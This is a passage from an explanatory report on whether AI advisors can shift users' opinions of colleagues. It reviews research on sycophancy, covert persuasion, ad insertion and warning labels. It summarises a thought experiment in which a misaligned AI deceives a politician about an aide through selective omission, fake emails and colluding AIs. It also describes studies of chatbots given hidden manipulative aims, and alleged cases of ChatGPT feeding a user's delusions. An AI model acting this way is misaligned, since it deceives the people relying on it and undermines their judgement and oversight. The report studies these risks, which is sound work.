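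It is unclear whether training on ratings makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite such responses. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference. The share of flagged conversations in the rated sample grew during 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause. For example, more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The findings come from one company's assistant, and rates at other companies could be quite different.

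### The death of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 in Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court on 11 December, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*.

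The alleged conversations include an extreme version of the influence that concerns Maya. Adams was upset that her son, Soelberg, had switched off her printer because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was being used to watch him. He later came to believe that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. His estate alleges that ChatGPT eventually convinced him that his mother wanted to kill him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a similar allegation in another suit, that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

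OpenAI called the Adams case deeply tragic and said it designs ChatGPT to calm people in distress and direct them to real-world support. Storyboard18 reported this response under the headline *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*, though the killing was not a shooting.

The state court later combined the Adams suit with a dozen others against OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had objected to facing two suits over the same events, but the judge found them different enough to continue side by side. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death, so the claims remain allegations.

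Even if a court accepted every allegation, the case would be weak evidence about typical users. Soelberg had a mental illness, and his family had noticed his paranoia and isolation. He might have come to suspect his mother even without ChatGPT. People also know about his conversations because of how they ended. Collecting more such cases would not show how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

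Evidence also affects delusions differently from ordinary beliefs. If Maya's advisor suggested that Tom was undermining her, she could ask another colleague and change her mind. Someone with a delusion of persecution may treat a colleague's denial as proof that the colleague is part of the plot. So the effect of an AI's agreement on Soelberg is a poor guide to its effect on Maya.

The case is better evidence of what an assistant can write than of how assistants affect most people. Soelberg posted some of his exchanges online, so part of the record does not depend on either side's lawyers, but the full transcripts were not public when Storyboard18 reported on the case in early 2026. Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution by relatives or coworkers, so the pattern may not be limited to one user or one company. Their figures suggest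 such conversations are rare.

### Evidence that AI can soften opinions

AI advice can also make people less attached to their first opinion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 decisions, most of them economic. The decisions included how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

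Each person worked through ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either immediately or after a chat of up to four minutes with an AI. The AI ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, in either an ordinary version or a version told to make people feel confident in their leaning. The researchers defined polarisation as the gap between people who had started out leaning in opposite directions:

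polarisation = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down.

Suppose that, without AI, people who lean towards generosity give away $2.00 and people who lean against it give 50 cents, a gap of $1.50. If a chat with the AI changes these amounts to $1.80 and 70 cents, the gap falls to $1.10, so the AI has brought the two groups closer.

In the experiment, the ordinary AI narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD on average, even though it was sycophantic and 62% of the points it raised favoured the user's leaning. The gap narrowed about as much in moral decisions as in other ones. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not make people significantly more polarised than those who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

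The most likely explanation is that the AI's information outweighed its flattery. Even a reply that mostly agrees with someone can mention a point they had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary AI made people slightly more accurate (by 0.12 SD), which supports this explanation.

The experiment has an important advantage over Cheng and colleagues' because it compared AI advice with no AI at all. It is strong evidence against the assumption that a flattering advisor always makes people more extreme. However, the participants made no decisions involving people they knew. Someone dividing money with a stranger has little reason to feel hurt and no reputation to defend in an old argument.

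The AI also had a fair description of each problem. In a quarrel, it often has only the user's version, so it can suggest that Tom may have had his reasons but can't know what they were. A personal AI advisor with access to Tom's messages could remind Maya that he apologised on Monday and had warned her about the delay the week before. It could also use that access to leave out the apology, but Conlon and Schwardmann's result makes it more plausible that an advisor would correct an unfair impression than the research on quarrels alone would suggest.

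Their findings on what users want are also more encouraging. Participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some support but dislike constant flattery, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, in which people preferred a supportive AI to a neutral or critical one.

Some people report that AI advice improved their opinion of a relative. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle personal relationships. One, a blind man they call Richard, thought his parents saw him as a burden when they refused to take him to his grandfather's funeral. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. Afterwards, Richard was more willing to talk to his parents and felt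 closer to his family. Another interviewee had lost all her money in a scam and felt that her parents were blaming her, until the AI suggested that they were worried.

About half of the interviewees reported little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half thought AI had helped. These proportions can't be applied to users in general. Wan and Hwang looked for people who had already used AI in this way, partly through personal contacts, and those with bad experiences may have been less likely to come forward. The interviewees were also judging the effect on themselves. Many valued AI because they thought it was neutral, but Cheng and colleagues' participants said much the same about an AI that had instructions to take their side.

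Richard's case is an example of AI changing a social judgement. The AI knew only what he had told it about his parents, so its kinder explanation was a guess, as a harsh one would have been. A few interviewees worried that this tendency to smooth things over might hide deeper problems in a relationship.

The interviews also suggest that it matters whom AI is compared with. Several people said they had turned to it because their friends always took their side. One complained that her female friends would immediately conclude that "the guy's just not good". Cheng and colleagues compared AI models with columnists and strangers on Reddit, who have no friendship to protect, and the models looked sycophantic. But Maya's advisor might be more balanced than her best friend, who has heard about Tom for months and can't stand him.

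## Do small, repeated nudges add up in everyday use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, but a personal AI advisor could slant its advice slightly every day for months. If each nudge had a lasting effect, the effects might add up to a large change that no single conversation would reveal. In the best test so far, on opinions about an economic policy, the effects added up to very little. Whether this would also be true of Maya's opinion of Tom depends on how often the advisor brings him up, how quickly each nudge fades, and what else she knows about him.

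### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

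Eight weeks of hidden argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point for the hidden argument and 21 for the open conversation. If ratings of a colleague have an SD of 20 points, a hidden effect of the same size would change Maya's rating of Tom by less than one point, and an open one would change it by about seven.

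This doesn't necessarily mean that hiding an argument weakens it. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of an AI that discussed conspiracy theories with people. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how much their belief fell. Removing the AI's instruction to persuade made no detectable difference either, as long as the AI could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect dropped sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoning.

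The gap between the hidden and open arguments may therefore come mostly from how much argument people heard. An open conversation can be argument from start to finish, whereas the stealth chatbot had to wait for somebody to mention the policy. If, for illustration, the topic came up for one participant in five and nobody else's opinion changed, an average shift of 0.034 SD would mean a shift of 0.17 SD among the people who raised it. Maya's advisor would not have to wait for her to mention Tom, because she reads its summary of his messages every morning.

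The direction of the arguments may also matter. The stealth chatbot always argued against what the person already thought, but an advisor that took Maya's side when she was annoyed with Tom would be arguing for a view she already leaned towards. The timing also favoured the open conversation, which came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade than that of a hidden argument from the first week.

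### Why one conversation can be so persuasive

Earlier survey experiments found large effects from open persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two such experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which leading AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

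| Human persuaders | Shift produced by humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also changed what people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

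Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage in the policy conversations. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

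An earlier study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also suggested that information makes AI more persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Telling models to use storytelling or appeal to people's moral values worked less well than telling them to use information.

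Personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This is somewhat reassuring about an advisor with a lot of information about its user, but the models in that study had much less. Depending on the method, they had a participant's initial opinion, a written explanation of it, and up to nine facts such as age and party. Maya's advisor has months of conversations and Tom's messages. The messages may matter more than any information about her. If persuasion depends on a supply of relevant facts, a few hundred emails would give the advisor plenty of true ones to choose from.

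A morning summary still leaves an AI little room to persuade by making many claims. It might contain one slanted sentence about Tom, whereas the AI in these experiments could make dozens of claims in 15 minutes. Each nudge would therefore probably have a tiny effect, and the total over a year would depend on how much of each effect lasted.

### A toy model of accumulation

The following model uses invented numbers. Suppose that Maya's advisor lowers her opinion of Tom by an amount *d* each week, and that she keeps a share *r* of whatever shift has already built up. After *n* weeks the total shift is

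*x*ₙ = *r* × *x*ₙ₋₁ + *d* = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is below 1, the total approaches a limit of *d* / (1 − *r*).

Let *d* be 0.02 SD, which is 0.4 points on Maya's scale, and let *r* be 0.9. The shift reaches 0.11 SD after eight weeks and eventually levels off at 0.20 SD, or 4 points, because the amount lost each week grows with the shift. At 0.20 SD, Maya loses a tenth of the shift each week, or 0.02 SD, and the next nudge replaces it.

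The long-run result depends heavily on how much of the shift she keeps:

| Share kept each week (*r*) | After 8 weeks | After a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.90 | 0.11 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 0.96 | 0.14 SD | 0.44 SD | 0.50 SD |
| 1.00 | 0.16 SD | 1.04 SD | None |

The shifts in these cases look fairly similar after eight weeks, but after a year the largest is ten times the smallest. Researchers therefore can't determine the longer-term shift from a two-month experiment unless they also know how quickly the effects fade.

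Follow-up surveys give conflicting estimates of *r*. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, which implies a weekly *r* of about 0.8. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which implies a weekly *r* of about 0.96. If people kept only 0.8 of a shift each week, almost none of it would have remained after ten months.

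The two studies used different models and issues, which may explain the mismatch. Another possible reason is that most of a shift fades quickly while a small part lasts much longer. If so, a single value of *r* is too simple, and the lasting part could matter a great deal for an advisor. If one-tenth of each weekly nudge of 0.02 SD never faded, those lasting parts would add up to 0.10 SD in a year and keep growing.

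Some shifts may not fade in the short term. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's moral judgements of described situations changed after short discussions with a chatbot, and the effects were somewhat larger two weeks later. Judging whether someone behaved badly is closer to Maya's opinion of Tom than judging an economic policy is. But two weeks is short, and this pattern seems unusual.

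The model can also be used to estimate the weekly nudge from the field experiment's result. If *r* is 0.9, a total of 0.034 SD after eight weeks implies a weekly nudge of only 0.006 SD, less than a third of the invented figure. The total would level off at 0.06 SD, about one point on Maya's scale. Unless some of the effect never faded, the stealth chatbot could have continued for years without making much difference.

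In real life the size of the nudge might also change over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through several sessions with a chatbot and found that over time they felt closer to it and rated it more competent and useful, whether or not it was personalised. If Maya came to trust her advisor more, each remark about Tom might carry more weight. She might also get used to its complaints and start to ignore them.

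Tom's reactions could also matter. If Maya became slightly colder towards him and he responded in kind, she would have a real reason to like him less, and her opinion could keep falling without further nudges from the advisor. But if he stayed friendly and delivered his work on time, that would raise her opinion again, which in the model means a lower *r*.

A shift of 4 points would change Maya's answer to her manager only if she was already close to undecided. If it did, the consequences could outlast the shift, because with Tom off the next project, she would see less of his work and have fewer chances to find out that she had been unfair.

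### How large a trial would have to be

Small effects are also hard to detect. For a trial that compares two equal groups, a common rule gives the number of people needed in each:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the true effect in SDs. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting one that is ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people.

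| Effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | About 120 |
| 0.20 SD (toy model, long run) | About 390 |
| 0.11 SD (toy model, eight weeks) | About 1,300 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of hidden argument) | About 13,600 |

Researchers need fewer people if they ask for everyone's opinion beforehand and adjust for it. If the answers before and after have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². With a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high, the last figure in the table drops from 13,600 to about 2,600.

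Velez and colleagues had just over 1,000 people per group if the groups were equal in size. Even with that correlation, a trial of this size would often miss an effect of 0.034 SD, so their estimate is probably best read as "close to zero". The true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. However, the trial would probably have detected an effect of 0.11 SD, and an effect close to that of the open conversation seems very unlikely.

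The same arithmetic applies to opinions of colleagues and friends. The three-week study of supportive AI averaged about 340 people per group, so it could easily have missed a shift of 0.1 SD. Randomised trials also typically last only weeks, and participants tend to drop out when they have to use a model on a schedule, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on extended use. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that studying questions on which people already hold strong views may take many interactions over a long period, because a few conversations are unlikely to change their minds.

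An AI company would have less trouble finding enough people. It could compare two versions of an advisor across millions of accounts and detect effects too small to show up in any university trial, provided it could measure what users thought of the people they knew.

### Could a trusted advisor turn someone against a colleague?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) describes a case much like Maya's but with higher stakes. An AI aims to convince a busy politician that a longtime aide is secretly undermining them. The AI has been the politician's best adviser for some time. The politician once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the mistake cost the state $40 million.

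Over the next month, evidence against the aide seems to come from everywhere. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has been absent. A think tank's report, written with AI, criticises the aide's record. Angry emails arrive from voters, some of them fake, about an issue the aide had said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI to defend the aide, it gives the weakest arguments it can find.

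Rushing mainly argues that the politician has good reasons to believe the AI that have nothing to do with the aide. The AI has usually been right, and checking everything it says would be slow. A politician who distrusted it might lose to rivals who didn't. The AI could also do much of the deceiving by highlighting some facts and leaving out others, with few outright lies. A second AI might expose the deception, but only if it was inclined to and in a position to do so.

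The essay is a thought experiment with pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the AI is better than people at every job that can be done remotely, that it is trying hard to deceive, that other AIs may cooperate with it, and that nobody has taken precautions. A commenter objected that politicians already depend on human experts with biases of their own, who have some influence but whom few people would call extremely persuasive. Rushing replied that an AI would be both trusted adviser and executive assistant, so it would also control much of what the politician read. The commenter accepted that very capable AIs would tempt people to defer to them on every question of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this.

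Maya's advisor already has a modest version of both roles. But besides using small nudges, Rushing's AI openly makes a serious accusation and conceals only its reason. The field experiment instead tested a chatbot that slipped in arguments when it could, so its small result doesn't rule out Rushing's scenario. The experiment with analysts and their coding agents is closer to that scenario, because the agents also argued openly for their side and usually got their way.

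Others doubt that AI's success at persuasion in experiments carries over to everyday life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants agree in advance to pay attention and may not care much about the topic. Tadepalli finds hardly any effect of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, but Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races.

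The election results are weak evidence on their own, because many things affect votes and an AI-generated advert is not a conversation. The reply rate is stronger evidence. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, separate persuasion into two steps, reaching someone with a message and getting that person to accept it. According to Simon, they estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, so the saving is not dramatic.

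Simon considers it easy to be persuasive, harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view the person already holds. A personal AI advisor largely has its user's attention already, since Maya opens it every morning and asks it about Tom herself. Tadepalli's argument also leaves this case open, because it deliberately excludes AI systems that influence people by controlling what they see.

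The second obstacle remains. People in the field experiment were already using the chatbot, so it had their attention, yet their views on the policy hardly changed. This makes the experiment more relevant to Maya than the midterms are. It is evidence against the idea that regular use alone gives an AI much influence over its user's opinions. It is weaker evidence about an AI that is its user's only source on a subject, as Maya's advisor nearly is on the mornings when she reads only its summary of Tom's emails.

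### Are opinions of acquaintances easier to move?

No trial seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence may come from elections, because voters form opinions of candidates as people. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for one side. The chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

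Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates, although the three elections differed in many other ways. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this explanation, which found that information persuaded voters more when they knew less about the candidate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), but this is only indirectly relevant because it compares two kinds of persuader.

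What probably matters most is how much of the user's information about a person comes through the advisor. As another toy calculation, let *s* be that share, and let *g* be how much worse the person looks in the advisor's account than in a neutral one. If Maya simply averages her sources according to how much each one tells her, then

shift in her rating = *s* × *g*.

Suppose the advisor's account makes people look 20 points worse. If a fifth of what Maya knows about Tom comes from the advisor, her rating of him falls by 4 points. If nine-tenths of what she knows about a new client comes from it, her rating of the client falls by 18. The real effects are probably less simple, since Maya might give more weight to a meeting with Tom than to ten summaries.

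On this view, a user's opinion of an acquaintance can be easier to shift than their opinion of an economic policy, while their opinion of a close colleague can be harder to shift. The share can also rise over time. When Maya started using her advisor, she still read many of Tom's messages herself. If she stops reading them because the summaries seem good enough, the advisor's influence over her opinion of him will grow, even if its slant stays the same and its earlier nudges had no lasting effect.

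## Can users notice the influence, and do warnings protect them?

Maya could notice that something is influencing her view of Tom, work out whether it favours or harms him, and resist it. People can do one of these without the others. She might suspect her advisor of bias but be wrong about the direction, or know that it is biased against Tom and still adopt its view. Most people whose advisors had hidden aims still rated those advisors as helpful, which suggests that noticing is hard. Warnings have roughly halved an AI's influence in some experiments and made no detectable difference in others.

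### Advertisements that people missed

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. For example, it might recommend a particular calorie-tracking app to someone who wanted a diet and exercise plan. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on writing and planning tasks, using a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one that put a small "Sponsored" link below each answer containing an ad.

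Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had picked them because they were popular. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked it. People using GPT-4o rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible than the version without ads.

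Each version had only about 30 users, and both underlying models are now old. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, so occasional ads might be even harder to spot.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), two of the researchers suggest looking for faint labels, unexpected mentions of little-known brands and abrupt changes in tone. This could expose advertisements, which have to name the product, but Maya has no such clue when a summary leaves out an apology.

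The experiment with sponsored books shows that people can notice a bias without being able to identify its direction. People who noticed the chatbot's persuasion could usually name the books it favoured. When the system only placed sponsored books first, the few people who suspected a bias did little better than guessing. Salvi and colleagues found that 24.4% of the books these people named were sponsored in the search engine group and 37.6% in the chatbot group, compared with about 20% for random guesses. Choosing which of Tom's messages to put at the top of a summary is closer to placement than to a sales pitch, so Maya might struggle to identify the slant. However, placement alone had little effect on which books people chose.

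### Feeling influenced and moving anyway

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss their rankings with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, and then rank the companies again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance, but presented it as its own judgement. For half the participants, the AI also connected its arguments to their age, job, household, income and values, without changing the evidence or the recommendation.

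With this personalisation, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. To see whether they had moved towards the AI, the researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company was out:

distance = places A is out + places B is out + places C is out.

If a participant ranks three items B, A, C and the AI ranks them A, B, C, then the positions of A and B each differ by one place, so the distance between the rankings is 2, out of a maximum of 4. On average, participants' rankings moved 1.48 closer to the AI's with personalised arguments and 0.98 closer without them.

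These participants were in a good position to notice the influence, because the AI's ranking stayed on the screen next to their own. Those who received personalised arguments reported more influence on their decision (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), but did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. They seem to have known that the AI was affecting them and changed their rankings anyway.

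It isn't clear that the participants should have resisted. All three companies were reasonable investments, and changing your mind after hearing a relevant argument can be sensible. The researchers also asked about influence only after the second ranking, so some participants may have inferred it from having changed their answer. The participants could not see that the AI would have argued just as firmly for a different ranking if the researchers had assigned one.

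Maya's advisor could personalise its case against Tom without adding any facts about him. "Tom has missed two deadlines" might affect her less than "You worked both of the last two weekends because Tom missed his deadlines".

People can also resist influence without noticing it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested interventions against dark patterns (design tricks that steer users) in conversations with AI. One kind of alert, shown at the relevant moment, made people less likely to comply, but it did not measurably increase how often they flagged the manipulation or how aware of it they reported being. So a company that judged its warnings by asking users whether they had felt manipulated could overlook a warning that worked.

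### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what happens when people learn exactly what a chatbot is trying to do. In late July, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal.

One group received no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

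The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI (at least 98% in every group). Among people who had seen no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave early, but the experiment required them to stay for at least two exchanges. Outside the experiment, some people might close the chat after reading such a notice, which would protect them further.

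The researchers chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, and tested only one model and one style of persuasion. They also note that people might get used to the disclosure and stop reacting to it, which is a risk for Maya because she would see hers every morning.

### A short general warning

A warning may not need to reveal the AI's particular aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a few sentences to read before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. The text explained that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to manipulate, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way".

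Two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans tested whether warnings reduce an AI's influence on people's views. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with participants, and in the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if they had started near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The absolute reduction was modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

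In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. This longer warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, not significantly different from the 3.2 points for the general warning. Both estimates are imprecise, and the general warning's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

If the result holds up, a company could protect users without first finding out what is wrong with a particular advisor. But the same warning would also appear above honest advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether the warning made people discount a balanced answer. If Maya's advisor had no slant and correctly reported four missed deadlines, a warning that halved its influence would leave her with a less accurate opinion of Tom.

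### Labelling tactics during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed kind of disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants asked an AI for advice on an everyday topic. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the flagged phrase, the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary tracked the whole conversation.

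People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points. The reduction was therefore

(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 = 78%.

DISARM lowered people's belief that the AI had good intentions by 0.84 SD compared with the other group, but lowered their intention to follow at least some of the AI's advice by only 0.52 SD.

The labels in this experiment were better than any a real product could easily offer. Before each reply, the AI wrote a plan stating which tactic and aim it would use, and DISARM took its labels from the plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text of the replies. Two researchers who labeled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

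Even a good classifier would have trouble with Maya's summaries, because it could highlight flattery or false urgency but not an apology that the summaries left out.

### Warnings that made no detectable difference

*Just the Facts* reports a less encouraging result on conspiracy theories. The AI reduced people's belief in a theory by 10.9 points when they weren't told its goal, and by 9.1 points when they knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. That difference could easily be due to chance.

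Only 132 people received the notice, and the comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the AI's total effect. The notice might have weakened persuasion by a quarter without the researchers detecting it, but they estimate a probability of at least 97% that at least half of the effect remained.

The experiment closest to Maya's situation also found that warnings gave little protection. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another version of the banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

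Both warnings made people trust the AI slightly less and see it as less objective. Neither significantly changed how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. With the stronger warning, people felt 0.09 SD less in the right, with a confidence interval from 0.20 SD less to 0.02 SD more. A third banner, which only identified the chatbot as AI, had no detectable effect on any measure.

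These results don't quite show that the warnings were useless. Every participant had a supportive AI, so the experiment could not measure how much the AI's support influenced them. If a supportive AI makes people feel 0.2 SD more in the right than a neutral one would, a warning that halved this effect would produce a change of 0.1 SD, close to the observed change. The results do rule out a large benefit, however. A user who trusts her advisor less may also wrongly assume that it no longer affects her.

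### What could reconcile the results

The table puts most of the results on a common scale, calculated as

reduction = 1 − (shift with the warning / shift without it).

| What people learned | Subject | Reduction in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The content is AI-generated (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Policy | None |
| The AI's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Policy | 50% |
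| AI can be biased or selective (Orchinik and Rand) | Politics | 46% |
| The tactics and aims behind each reply (Smith and colleagues) | Everyday advice | 78% |
| The AI will try to change your mind (*Just the Facts*) | Conspiracy theories | 17%, possibly chance |
| The AI may agree when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Own quarrel | No detectable change |

The subject probably explains some of the variation. Political questions usually have good arguments on both sides, so someone who learns that the AI is arguing for one side has reason to think it left something out. Many conspiracy theories have much stronger evidence against them than for them, so knowing that the AI wants to debunk a theory about the moon landing doesn't make its evidence any weaker. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

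The content of the warning may matter too. Their warning was that the AI might be selective, and telling people which side it was on had no measurable additional effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that the AI was hiding its purpose. In the conspiracy experiment, people were told that the AI would try to persuade them, but they were given no particular reason to think it would withhold evidence. Perhaps the most useful warning is that people are hearing only part of the story, but this is a guess, because no experiment has tested that message separately from the others.

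Warnings may also work better against arguments than against other kinds of influence. People can discount an argument after learning that it is one-sided, but it is less clear how they could discount the feeling of being understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through that feeling, which their warnings left unchanged. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiment, where the influence may have come from the act of writing. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

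Maya's questions about Tom fall into more than one of these categories. Whether he sent the figures on Thursday is a factual question, but whether he is unreliable is more like a political one, since she could make a fair case either way. A warning might therefore help her most when the advisor argues that Tom is unreliable, and least when it comforts her after a row with him.

### Disclosure depends on someone who knows

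Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's instructions because they had written them, and Smith and colleagues could label the hidden aims because they had designed the AI to record them. Outside an experiment, accurate disclosure depends on someone who knows about the slant and is willing to reveal it.

For many slants, nobody both knows about the slant and is willing to warn the user about it. If Maya's employer has told her advisor to favour her manager's interests, the employer knows but may prefer not to tell her. If one of Tom's rivals has planted a false claim in the advisor's memory, the rival knows and the provider probably doesn't. If the advisor describes blunt writers unkindly because of its training, perhaps nobody knows. Maya could still be given a general warning in each case, but she couldn't learn from it whether to think better or worse of Tom than the advisor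 suggests.

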